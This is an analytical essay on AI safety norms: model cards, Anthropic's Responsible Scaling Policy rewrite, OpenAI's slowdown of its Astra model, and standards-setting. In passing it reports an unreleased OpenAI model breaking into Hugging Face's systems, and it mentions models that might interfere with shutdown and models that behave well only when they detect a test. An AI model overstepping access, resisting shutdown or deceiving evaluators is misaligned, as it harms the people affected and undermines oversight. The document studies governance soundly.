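Developers have come much closer to agreement on what to publish alongside a model. In January 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed "model cards", short documents stating what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. OpenAI published one with GPT-2 that November and another with GPT-3 in 2020, even though it had changed its release method between the two models.

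The cards have grown since then. In March 2023, OpenAI published a "system card" for GPT-4, which covered the model, its safeguards and the dangers that testers had found. Anthropic now publishes long system cards at launch, while Google and Meta still call theirs "model cards".

Some developers have published model or system cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. Critics complained each time. Google had called its early version experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. These explanations suggest that both companies accepted the norm of publishing a card with a major release, but claimed an exception.

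Documentation spread more easily than any release norm because it is compatible with all of them. A company can publish a model card whether it sells the model or gives it away, without losing revenue or control. Once most developers publish cards, readers know what to look for and notice when one is missing. California requires a report with each new model, which makes part of this custom a legal duty.

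A model card can still omit a great deal. Meta published one with Muse Spark Open but promised the full evaluation report only "soon". Such a delay matters more for an open-weight model than for one the company can withdraw, because people have already downloaded the weights by the time the report appears. Kitson notes that European law exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but only if they pose no systemic risk.

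The custom of publishing a card also depends on developers releasing their models. If they keep their strongest models internal, there is no release date at which outsiders expect a card. Developers must send California summaries of internal risks, but these do not replace a document that independent researchers can check.

### Why several release norms survive

Different release norms coexist largely because, under Arthur's rule, adopters switch only when the rival norm's lead in number of adopters exceeds the strength of their own preference divided by the value of one more adoption. Suppose OpenAI prefers paid access by 10 units because of the revenue, and each additional company that publishes weights makes publishing worth 0.1 units more to OpenAI. OpenAI would then switch only if open weights led by more than 100 companies. There are about a dozen leading developers, so the lead could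 never get that large.

Each additional developer that adopts a release norm adds little to the norm's value, because customers do not need all models to be released in the same way. When a railway chose an unusual gauge, workers had to move freight between trains. A programmer can buy access to Muse Spark Open from seven hosting companies and use it much like a closed model, so may not care whether the weights are public. People who prefer to run the model themselves can use any of several free programs that also run its Chinese rivals.

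These programs create a network effect for open weights as a whole, since each new model gives people more reason to improve the software and each improvement helps the next model. But they also make it easy to switch from one model to another. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out first.

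A release norm can become less attractive to a company as more of its competitors adopt it. When most American developers kept their best models closed, Meta could offer the most capable American open-weight model even though that model was well behind the frontier. A tenth company selling access to a similar closed model would have had more trouble getting noticed. These falling returns help keep the market split between open and closed release, much as they keep the market shared in Arthur's hydroelectric example.

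Companies' preferences also change with their circumstances. Meta favoured open weights when it had no model that customers would pay much for, and closed its best models once it could charge for them. If Moonshot or Zhipu took the lead over American companies, they might well close their best models too. Norms could then converge because the companies wanted the same thing, even if none of them copied another.

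Lock-in therefore requires an early start, a choice that excludes its rivals, and adopters who gain enough from matching one another to outweigh their individual preferences. AI developers gain little from matching one another's release norms, though the public may gain much more. A company that withholds a dangerous ability protects people only until another publishes a model with that ability, so the most permissive developer able to build such a model determines how long that protection lasts.

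## Can an established safety norm be changed?

Developers never settled on one release norm, but by early 2026 they had adopted the safety framework as a norm. That February, Anthropic, which had published the first such framework, rewrote it and withdrew its best-known promise. Anthropic kept the norm's form, a public document with capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. It reduced the norm's demands, which are what the document obliges a company to do, especially when safeguards are not ready in time. Whether the norm itself changed therefore depends on whether one means its form or its demands.

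### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the policy was rewritten, was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company would have to stop if a model became too capable for its safeguards.

The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many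 people thought the promise was binding.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026) dropped the promise itself. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

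The rewrite relaxed other demands too. The research organisation RAND grades the security of model weights on a five-level scale. Anthropic had planned to reach roughly the fourth level, which should stop state-backed thieves, before building much more capable models, but it now only recommends that level to the industry. It had also promised a written case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new threshold for AI research is much higher and requires a model to be able to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had in place.

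### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help a team of experts make a biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry but does not promise to meet it alone. Under that standard, every developer should make a strong argument that neither ordinary use of the model nor theft of its weights would make an attack with such a weapon significantly more likely.

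Anthropic now lists its goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its own progress. By 2 April it had met two goals by launching some ambitious security research and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is not a demanding goal, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

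Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must estimate the overall danger from the company's public models, and from internal models that pose significant extra risks, and explain why the benefits justify that danger. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must describe those rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Outside review is required only if a model could dramatically speed up research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version of the report.

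| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing safeguards against biological and chemical misuse | Required | Required |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Required | Recommended to the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, with an exception for careless rivals | Explain the decision; pause only in certain cases |
| Plans for later safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | Specific public goals that Anthropic may revise |

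### Karnofsky's case against a "sacred cow"

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, led the rewrite. He argued that people had come to treat the policy as a "sacred cow", so that any loosening looked dishonourable even if it was an improvement. He had always regarded the first version as a draft. Although the policy's details were easy to edit, its core was hard to change. He began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it.

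Karnofsky thought the old policy worked when it set a goal that was difficult but possible. To meet its Level 3 standard, Anthropic built filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, which required cooperation from teams across the company. He doubts that this would have happened without the policy. The next level seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves within about two years, which he thought impossible without pausing development, perhaps for years. Staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope that the deadline never came.

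Karnofsky also thought the prospect of a pause distorted risk assessments. Suppose, as an invented example, that assessors think there is a 40 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Missing a real danger would mean a loss of 100 units, while a false alarm would mean a loss of 20 from unnecessary safeguards. They should declare the threshold crossed, because the expected loss is 12 from a false alarm and 40 from a missed danger. If a false alarm would also halt the company's development, bringing the loss to 100, its expected loss rises to 60, and the assessors now have reason to declare the model safe on the same evidence. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt this pressure.

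A pause might also fail to persuade anyone else. Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected a wide zone in which companies could show neither. A company that paused as soon as it entered that zone would look alarmist, and its competitors would gain investors and staff.

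His account of the pressure on assessors is credible, partly because it reflects badly on his own employer. But a company can relieve that pressure either by removing the consequences of an unwelcome finding or by letting somebody else make the finding. Anthropic removed the consequences straight away, but made assessment by others compulsory only for models with a very high level of ability. Its reports may become more honest as a result, but a report that a model is dangerous no longer stops the company from releasing it.

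Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and would rather it admitted this than made a promise it would not keep. Yet they pointed out that the promise had made it more damaging to Anthropic's reputation to go ahead without adequate safeguards. A real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and a worrying paragraph in a Risk Report will not get the same attention. They added that a company that thinks only collective action can solve the problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

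### What other developers did afterwards

Williams and Freund feared that companies which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding roadmaps or risk reports to compensate. By late 2026 this had not clearly happened at the largest developers.

OpenAI kept a safety requirement that Anthropic had dropped. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, once a model reaches a "Critical" threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached that level of ability. It slowed Astra's development, as the framework required. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have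 been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

The slowdown was expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to one kind of training for models intended for release. The largest planned run of that kind was still on hold when OpenAI published the post on 18 August. New monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

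Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause is only a partial counterexample, because it was brief, OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and the framework was not the only cause. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI might have paused after that even without the framework. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and, in *Path to Astra*, set out stronger safeguards for its release.

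OpenAI is also rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models are approaching thresholds that OpenAI mostly wrote in 2023. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when levels that had looked clear became ambiguous as models approached them. But the changes OpenAI announced in August added safeguards, which now cover more of the training process.

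Meta has renamed its framework. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), an essay on who is responsible when a model misbehaves, cites an October 2026 version called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta still commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable. The Google DeepMind framework that Singhal cites dates from September 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, and already covered models that might interfere with attempts to shut them down.

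Some of OpenAI's other steps do resemble Anthropic's. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations, five months after Anthropic did. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, which goes further in some ways than the outside review Anthropic had promised. The order of events is poor evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic. New laws could have prompted both companies' legal documents, and the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI its own reason to invite outsiders in.

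### How a weakening could pass from company to company

Several developers had made their safeguards depend on their rivals' actions well before version 3.0. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. That April, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So Anthropic was not the first to distinguish its advice to the industry from its own promises.

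These clauses have a sensible purpose. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, strict safeguards at another company protect fewer people and may send customers to the careless one. OpenAI also requires itself to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

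Even with those conditions, one developer's weaker safeguards could lead others to weaken theirs. Suppose five developers all have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and one then releases a model with safeguards rated 2. The other four could each drop to 3 and still have stronger safeguards than that developer, but the average would fall from 8 to 2.8. Each of the four could argue, perhaps correctly, that its own change added little to the existing danger, although together the four changes might add a lot.

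How far the weakening goes depends on the details of each company's clause. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined people who each join a riot once a certain number of others have. Suppose, similarly, that one developer would relax its safeguards unprompted, a second after one rival had, a third after two, a fourth after three and a fifth after four. All five end up relaxing them. If the second developer's clause instead requires two rivals to relax first, only the first developer does, and the other four keep their safeguards.

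Mistaken beliefs about rivals could also start such a sequence. Karnofsky observed that companies know little about one another's safeguards, or about models that rivals use only internally. A developer might relax its protection because it wrongly believes a rival's is weak, and other developers could then respond to that real change.

### Promises to match stronger safeguards

Anthropic made three promises in version 3.0 that depend on what rivals do, but in the opposite direction. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically speed up research.

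- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall protection or delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

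The first two still contain a duty to pause, though the conditions are demanding. A clause that permits weaker safeguards can apply when just one rival is careless, but the second promise applies only if every relevant rival is careful. If there are five rivals and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being careful, there is a 33 percent chance that all five are careful and a 67 percent chance that at least one is not. Anthropic also needs strong evidence that the rivals are careful. If it has an independent 50 percent chance of getting that evidence for each careful rival, the chance that the promise applies falls to about 1 percent. With only two rivals, it would be 16 percent.

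The third promise applies if even one rival does better, so it is more likely to matter in practice. It could spread a good safeguard just as the other clauses could spread a bad one, but only if the safeguard is cheap and visible enough to copy. Williams and Freund encouraged other companies to make similar promises. Karnofsky expected little from them either way and saw them mainly as a statement of intent.

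In April 2026 Anthropic stated explicitly that it was free to pause. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of the three promises applies. This helps staff who want to argue for a pause, but it gives competitors and the public no commitment to hold the company to.

### Drift that nobody decides on

A company may also weaken its safety standards gradually, without ever deciding to. People can come to see a breach of a standard as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this idea, called the normalization of deviance, from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

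Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. NASA had fallen behind its launch schedule, and the burden of proof shifted to those who wanted to wait. The night before *Challenger*'s final launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight.

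People can easily overestimate how much past success shows about safety. *Challenger* was on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth mission when it broke apart. If each flight had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A developer that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe has even weaker evidence of safety, particularly if each model is more capable than the last.

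Barkett and colleagues identify three causes besides false comfort: pressure to produce, information that does not reach the people who decide, and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee. They find all four in AI development. Their historical cases are *Challenger*, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, chosen because investigators documented them well. The paper acknowledges that, because all three ended badly, they cannot show how often organisations with the same habits avoid disaster. It also acknowledges that revisions to safety policies are equally consistent with drift and with learning.

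The paper offers a partial way to tell learning from drift. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new information about safety. If they are drifting, the revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and exceptions for rivals should become more entrenched. Anthropic's change log allows a small test of this.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
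|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Roadmap and Risk Reports |
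| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Trust can demand outside review of a Risk Report |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff, see the full Risk Report | Anthropic must disclose when it removes information |

The record is mixed. Anthropic gave practical reasons for most of the looser terms. For example, it found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. Version 2.2 looks more like drift, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard days before first having to meet it. The exception for rivals grew from a provision for a remote emergency in 2023 into a main reason for the 2026 rewrite, which also fits the prediction. OpenAI's changes in August 2026 fit the other pattern, since they followed a break-in and a worrying test result.

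Version 3.0 doesn't fit the theory of normalization of deviance well. NASA's managers no longer saw the eroded seals as a breach of their standards, whereas Anthropic announced what it was giving up, explained why and invited criticism. Anthropic's change is closer to an open renegotiation than to drift, though it may be good or bad on its merits. Normalization of deviance is more likely in small decisions that nobody announces, such as how to interpret an ambiguous test.

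### Why two willing companies may both wait

Besides letting demands fall too easily, an industry can keep an established norm even when every company would welcome a better one. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found that firms will switch to a new standard if they all prefer it and know that the others do too. If they are unsure of each other's preferences, they may keep the old standard, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia.

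Suppose two developers use the same weak test and a better one becomes available. Each can switch now, or wait and see what the other does. A willing developer's payoffs, compared with no change, are as follows.

| | Rival switches | Rival keeps the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer switches | 4 | −6 |
| Developer keeps the old test | −1 | 0 |

A developer that switches alone loses 6 because nobody can compare its results with its rival's. If a willing developer knows that its rival is willing too, it switches at once, and the rival follows because following is worth 4 and staying behind is worth −1. But suppose some developers dislike the new test and would never switch, and each company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is one of these. Switching first is then worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 on average, while waiting for the rival to move is worth at least 0. Two willing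 developers would therefore both wait, and each would miss the gain of 4. A developer needs to be more than 60 percent sure that its rival is willing before it gains, on average, by switching first.

Companies can solve this by talking, because two that are both willing to switch have every reason to tell each other. The southern American railways that changed gauge together in 1886 had an association where they could talk. But Farrell and Saloner found that when firms' interests differ, a firm that would lose from the change can block it by announcing its opposition, even if the switch would have benefited the group as a whole.

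Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards could help, since a rival that moves first may then expect Anthropic to follow. If the promise raised the rival's confidence that it would be followed from 50 to 70 percent, going first would be worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. But one company must still go first, and two companies that each prefer to go second could wait a long time. By December 2026 OpenAI was calling for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, arguing that a company holding back alone can lose ground.

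The model applies only if the companies would prefer to change together, and Karnofsky doubts that they would agree to slow down. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Talking would not help with them, because they are not held back by uncertainty. Companies might still agree among themselves on a better test, which would be little burden to each once everyone used it, but an agreement to pause probably needs a government that can punish anyone who breaks it.

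### How large a committed minority has to be

Experiments on simpler conventions suggest that a minority can change an established norm if it is large enough and refuses to compromise. For *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues divided 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed each pair a picture of a face to name. Both players earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they did not. Players saw only the results of their own pairings, yet each group soon settled on one name.

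The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name. When the confederates made up less than about a quarter of the group, the old name survived. At a quarter or more, most of the other players switched. The change could be abrupt, and in one case a single extra person made the difference between failure and success. Players choose the name that has worked in recent rounds, so when a steady minority uses the new name, some players eventually fail several times in a row with the old one and switch. Everyone else then encounters the new name more often.

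The threshold can differ from 25 percent. That figure came from a mathematical model as well as the experiment, and in the model the threshold rises if players remember more past rounds. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) found a much wider range when language models played a similar game. Populations of 24 or more copies of a model agreed on a name without central direction. The committed minority needed to overturn it ranged from about 2 to 67 percent of the population, depending on the model and on which name was already in use.

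Some names were harder to replace because the populations of models had a collective bias. Even when individual models showed no preference between two names on their first choice, whole populations settled on one of them more often than expected by chance. The bias came from how the models reacted to early successes and failures. An outcome that recurs in most reruns may therefore be weak evidence of what the participants would have chosen alone.

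These games are not good evidence that any three of the twelve companies with frameworks, a quarter of them, could change the norm. The names in the games were equally good and players gave up nothing by using them, whereas a company can lose customers by adopting a stricter safeguard. Developers also differ greatly in influence, and they can see what the whole industry is doing instead of meeting one rival at a time. If three determined companies could tip the others, they could get them to drop a safeguard just as well as to adopt one.

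The importance of commitment does carry over. The confederates succeeded because they kept using the new name whether or not anyone joined them. Before 2026, Anthropic came fairly close to playing that role for the promise to pause. It can no longer do so for its strictest safeguards, because under version 3.0 they depend on what other companies do. It can still do so for Risk Reports and roadmaps, which it has promised to publish even if nobody else does.

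### Why the form outlasts the demands

A company can keep a framework's form more easily than it can meet the framework's demands, which become most burdensome just when it has to honour them. Abandoning the form is also more conspicuous, because anyone can notice a missing document, while noticing that a threshold has moved takes time and expertise.

Safety frameworks are easier to weaken than to abandon, and law widens that gap. California lets a large developer weaken its framework if it explains why, but does not let it abandon the framework. Anthropic counts such laws among the successes of its original policy, and they would have allowed everything it did to that policy in February 2026.

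Keeping a norm's form can still make requirements easier to enforce later. OpenAI defined a "Critical" level when none of its models was close to it. When Astra approached that level in August 2026, the company already had a name for the problem, a group of senior staff responsible for it, and a published rule requiring safeguards before further development.

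## When should people who set safety norms commit, and how?

People who want to influence a safety norm have the most power before developers settle on one, when nobody yet knows which norm would work best. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time people know enough, control "has become costly and slow".

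In the 1980s, Paul David stated the dilemma more precisely for markets with increasing returns. He thought a government has only a narrow window in which it can easily redirect such a market, and cannot be sure when that window will close. He called such a government a "blind giant" because it has the most influence when it knows the least. He also worried about "angry orphans", people who have invested in the losing option and no longer have any support for it.

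The dilemma does not always hold. According to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), it rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and Collingridge criticised it and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that industrial democracies have controlled many new risks quite well. Often the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with air pollution. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to understand, but a few competent organisations ran them and could build in several layers of protection. Control has been much harder when the cause of harm was new, the danger depended on how people responded to the technology, or the technology was a broad and poorly defined set of abilities.

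AI poses both familiar and newer safety problems. Thieves who copy a model's weights probably break into computers much as other thieves do, so developers can commit to security rules fairly early. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test is a newer kind of problem, so the case for continuing to pursue several approaches is stronger.

### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose a government institute must choose one of two norms for testing models. If it chooses now, it has a 60 percent chance of picking the better one, and a year of research would raise that to 80 percent. The better norm is worth 10 units a year to society and the worse one 6. A year with no common norm is worth 3, because companies still take some precautions of their own.

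Choosing now is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 a year on average. Waiting is worth 3 in the first year and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 in every year after that. Over *T* years from today, waiting is better when

3 + 9.2(*T* − 1) > 8.4*T*,

which simplifies to *T* > 7.75. Waiting therefore pays only if the choice will last longer than 7.75 years. Over five years, choosing now is worth 42 units and waiting 39.8. Over twenty years, waiting wins by 177.8 to 168.

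The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If companies' own precautions were worth 6 a year instead of 3, it would take only four years for waiting to produce more total benefit than acting now. If the research raised the chance of a good choice to just 70 percent, it would take 14.5 years. Someone who expects AI to change beyond recognition within five years has a strong reason to act now, unless the early choice would also constrain whatever came next.

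Now suppose the choice isn't permanent. The institute can choose a norm now, do the same research while companies use it, and switch after a year. It then gets 8.4 units of benefit in the first year instead of 3, and afterward does as well as an institute that waited, apart from any losses from switching. Choosing early is better as long as those losses average less than 5.4 units. If the research leads to a switch 40 percent of the time, choosing early is better unless each switch loses at least 13.5 units, which is more than a year's benefit from the better norm.

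Easy revision is a strong argument for acting early, but only if the institute would learn as much after choosing as it would by waiting. When companies all use one norm, they learn mostly about that norm, just as the operators of light-water reactors learned mostly about that design. They also train staff and write software for the norm, which makes switching more expensive each year. An early choice stays easy to revise only if someone keeps testing the alternative.

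### Whether to help the leader or the laggard

If companies have already started to choose, a norm-setter must also decide which option to back. In *Standards battles and public policy*, Cabral and Kretschmer add a policymaker to Arthur's model of two competing technologies. Most adopters prefer the better technology, but the policymaker does not know which one that is. The policymaker can subsidise or order a few adoptions of either.

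A policymaker who cares only about current adopters should back the leader immediately, because this gives the largest group more fellow adopters. One who cares only about future adopters should wait until the leader is about to lock in, then back the laggard with just enough adoptions to halve the leader's advantage. By then, the policymaker has learned as much as they will from the contest. If the leader is better, it will probably still win.

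For example, suppose 60 percent of adopters prefer the better technology, and a lead of 6 locks the market in. Without intervention, the market settles on the better technology 92 percent of the time. If a policymaker cuts the lead from 6 to 3 just before lock-in, that rises to 96 percent, which halves the chance of a mistake. But it takes about 25 choices on average to reach lock-in, and the intervention adds about 15 more. AI has only a dozen or so leading developers, so the industry would run out of adopters before lock-in.

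The model also defines the better technology as the one most adopters prefer, which is a poor guide to the merit of a safety norm. David's general advice, which Cabral and Kretschmer quote, still applies: government can "try to delay the market from committing". They add that a policymaker with moderate patience may do best to favour neither side.

Mobile phone standards show the benefits of both committing early and waiting. European authorities committed to one digital standard in the late 1980s, before any network used it, while American regulators let several compete. Europeans adopted the phones faster and could use them more easily away from home, but these advantages faded as the technology matured. The next generation of standards on both continents used a technique called CDMA, which had survived because American regulators allowed competition.

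### Five routes to a norm

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) compares ways for companies to make their products work together. Negotiation in a standards body produces agreement more often than open rivalry does, and probably better technical choices, because engineers compare the options directly. But members who can block a proposal can also delay it for a long time. Following a powerful company or government is quicker, and the quality of the result depends on the leader. Farrell and Simcoe warn that evidence on how these routes perform in practice is limited.

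Companies gain less from following safety norms than from following standards for plugs and file formats. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, note that companies readily adopt standards that their products need in order to connect. Most AI standards instead aim to prevent harm to other people, so companies usually need a push from the law, their customers or their critics to follow them.

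The table compares five routes to an AI safety norm. Its entries are rough judgements, apart from the times for formal standards.

| Route | Time needed | Main strength | Main weakness | Ease of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company's example | Months | Somebody has to make it work in practice | It suits the company that wrote it | Easy for that company |
| Industry body | Months | Experts from several developers | Members may avoid costly demands | Fairly easy if members agree |
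| Government institute | Months | Expertise without a product to sell | Needs political support and access to models | Easy |
| Formal standards body | 18 to 36 months | Wide participation and recognition | Slow, and costly to take part in | Review every few years |
| Law | Often more than a year | Can bind unwilling companies | Details go out of date | Hard, unless an agency can update the details |

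Anthropic's first safety framework shows the advantage of a company publishing its own framework, since other companies could read a document already in use instead of a proposal. Industry bodies include the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023, and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks. Government institutes are more independent of developers than industry bodies are, but less independent of politicians. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

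Companies that can choose who certifies them may pick the most lenient certifier. Farrell and Simcoe describe a model in which the owner of a technology seeks approval from the friendliest body that its customers still trust. An AI developer could choose a safety certifier the same way. Competition between norm-setters preserves alternatives, but it can also lower standards unless someone outside the industry can tell a demanding certificate from an easy one.

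Combining routes may work better than relying on one. Farrell and Simcoe describe another model in which a standards body gathers information about the rival options, and then a powerful outsider breaks the deadlock. This often works better than either choosing immediately without that information or letting the body argue indefinitely. For AI safety, an institute could compare the options and a regulator could set a deadline for its own decision.

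### Settled matters and frontier matters

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and similar bodies. The experts respected these bodies' procedures and broad membership; ISO and IEC's joint AI committee, for example, had 45 participating countries and 25 observers. But an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and one interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months just to feel comfortable taking part. Efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because new members reopened questions the others had nearly agreed on.

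Even when membership is wide, some members can have more influence than others. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Some newer AI companies, such as OpenAI, were largely absent, so the companies with the most relevant experience did not always take part.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" matters (well-established problems and general management practices), and that industry consortia and government institutes should write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" matters, such as how to test the newest models. For example, a formal standard might require a company to run the tests on an institute's current list and record the results. The institute could then update the list without a new round of international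 negotiation.

This division of labour makes sense, though the interviews were about bias in language models, which Roberts and Ziosi do not present as representative of AI standards in general. Its drawback is that by the time a question counts as settled, companies have usually been using somebody's first answer for years. A formal body that waits for agreement may simply ratify the norm that came first, and its approval then makes that norm harder to replace. To avoid this, the body would have to find out whether companies agree because they compared alternatives or because they never had any.

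*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining company frameworks with existing standards for managing risk. It compares five companies' frameworks with standards such as ISO 31000, a general guide used in many industries. The frameworks were better than the standards on matters specific to advanced AI, including dangerous abilities and stress tests by outsiders, but worse at defining risk, justifying the level a company will accept, and checking whether the whole system works. Many frameworks name a threshold without explaining how likely or severe the harm would be at that point.

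A combined approach would correct some accidental features of the template that companies copied from one another. Medical-device makers and airlines have spent decades on problems that AI developers started to write about in 2023, so methods from those industries offer ideas from outside the small network that shaped the frameworks. But the standards are often abstract and predate today's general-purpose models. A company could follow every heading in ISO 31000 and still use a test that misses the danger. Ziosi and colleagues also note that ISO reviews its standards every five years, while IEC's reviews can be 3 to 12 years apart.

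Kristina Fort argued in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024) that government institutes should have a central role because they combine technical staff, official status and a mandate to work with other countries. They could take part in several groups at once, some with close allies and others including China or the whole world, and keep the results consistent. Roberts and Ziosi found that links between the institutes and the formal bodies still appeared weak. Fort's proposal would improve coordination, but if every group relies on the same institutes, one institute's mistake could spread to all the groups.

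Formal standards remain well behind frontier AI development. ISO and IEC published their main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, and companies including Anthropic have been certified. Roberts and Ziosi describe even this degree of adoption as exceptional among AI standards. The standard covers how an organisation runs its AI work but does not specify which AI capabilities are too dangerous.

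The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards to support the AI Act. A company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but they were not ready, and that November it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months. The standards mainly concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For the most capable general-purpose models, companies instead rely on the Code of Practice, which took under a year to draft.

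America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works faster because it can publish voluntary guidance without an international vote. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on automated benchmark tests for language models. It has also tried "zero drafts", early texts that it writes with varied contributors and then offers to formal standards bodies. These may save time, but whoever writes the first draft gains an early advantage, so commissioning two separate drafts would be wise.

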